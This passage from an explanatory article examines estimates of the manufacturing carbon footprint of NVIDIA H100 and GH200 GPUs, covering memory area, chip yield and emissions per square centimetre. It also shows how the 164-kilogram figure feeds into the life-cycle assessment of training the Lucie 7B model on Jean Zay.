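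Judging by the published numbers, the researchers probably counted each memory stack or package as one die. At the 3.45 kilograms per square centimetre that Morand and colleagues took from the ADEME study, the GH200's 23 kilograms correspond to 6.6 square centimetres, close to the footprint of six stacks. Fitting 90 gigabytes into that area would take about 14 gigabytes per square centimetre, seven times the density in Morand's formula. The GH200's ordinary processor has another 480 gigabytes of memory, to which the researchers assign 45 kilograms. By the same calculation, that memory would need 20 times the formula's density, and no memory die comes close.

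If this inference is right, the ADEME study substantially understates the GH200's footprint, which it puts at 318 kilograms including transport and disposal. ADEME's page for the English edition, *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a range of 60 to 150 kilograms for the cards in the study, but the GH200 exceeds that range even without a correction.

#### Discarded processors

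The ADEME study also assigns a lot to the processor, 83 kilograms for the GH200's H100 die. The cause appears to be yield. Lees-Perasso and colleagues assume one defect per ten square centimetres and use Murphy's formula, which allows for defects that cluster:

Yield = ((1 − e^(−A·D)) ÷ (A·D))²

For an H100 die, this gives a yield of 47 percent. A wafer holds about 63 such dies, so 29 or 30 work, which comes to 24 square centimetres of wafer per working die. Dividing 83 kilograms by that area gives 3.5 kilograms per square centimetre, almost the same as for memory.

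But NVIDIA can salvage many flawed H100 dies. If 87.5 percent of dies were usable, the processor's footprint would fall from 83 to 44 kilograms, close to NVIDIA's estimate of 42. The teardown studies therefore probably overstate the processor's footprint and understate the memory's, and the two errors partly cancel in the total.

#### Emissions per square centimetre

Morand's formula avoids the problem with stacks because it calculates silicon area from memory capacity. At its assumed density, 80 gigabytes take up 43 square centimetres of silicon, five times the area of the H100's processor die. The remaining difference from NVIDIA's estimate is in the emissions per square centimetre. Spread over the same area, NVIDIA's 68 kilograms would be 1.6 kilograms per square centimetre, less than half of Morand's 3.45.

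The lower value fits the other evidence better. imec's virtual fab gives 2.0 kilograms per square centimetre for a 3 nm processor wafer with full abatement, and DRAM has far fewer wiring layers. Yield losses, poor abatement and the extra steps for stacking could push memory above 1.6 kilograms, but probably not to 3.45. NVIDIA's figure could still be too low if it relies on data from memory makers that left out a major gas, as Samsung did with NF3 until 2024.

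Memory is probably the largest part of an H100's footprint, as NVIDIA reports. Google's TPU study also found that memory was a major source of manufacturing emissions. A firmer answer would require NVIDIA or a memory maker to publish the silicon area in a memory stack, the yield after stacking and the emissions per wafer.

### How later studies use the 164 kilograms

Assessments of AI models already use NVIDIA's figure. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) applied it to the 1,456 H100 GPUs of the French supercomputer Jean Zay in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. They acknowledge that the figure's scope is partial and recommend checking it against ACT and other estimates.

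The researchers attribute 417.5 tonnes of CO2e a year to this part of the supercomputer, 46 percent from manufacturing and 54 percent from operation. The manufacturing share includes storage, cooling and power equipment, and a small amount from diesel and refrigerant leaks. Training Lucie took about 575,000 GPU-hours and accounted for 21 tonnes of CO2e, at 36.7 grams per GPU-hour.

This split looks very different from the one the A100 study found for BLOOM, another language model trained in France. There, using the cards caused 87 percent of the climate impact. Much of the difference comes from the carbon intensity assumed for electricity. Léobet and colleagues use 21.7 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the French grid operator's figure for 2024, while Falk and colleagues use 90 grams, from a database that includes grid losses and imports. At 90 grams, manufacturing's share of Jean Zay's footprint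 would fall from 46 to 17 percent.

Manufacturing's share of the footprint also depends on the assumed lifetime. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making the GPUs and their host computers over ten years, including four years of lighter use, whereas the A100 study assumes three years in total. If Jean Zay replaced this equipment after five years, manufacturing would account for 55 percent of the annual footprint.

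The dispute over the GPU's own footprint matters much less here. The H100s account for 239 of the 2,169 tonnes from making all the equipment, or 11 percent. Using Morand's figure of 225 kilograms per GPU instead of 164 would raise the annual total by only 2 percent. Each group of four GPUs adds 656 kilograms, while the host computer they share adds 1,400, so a better estimate for the host could change the result more than a better estimate for the H100.
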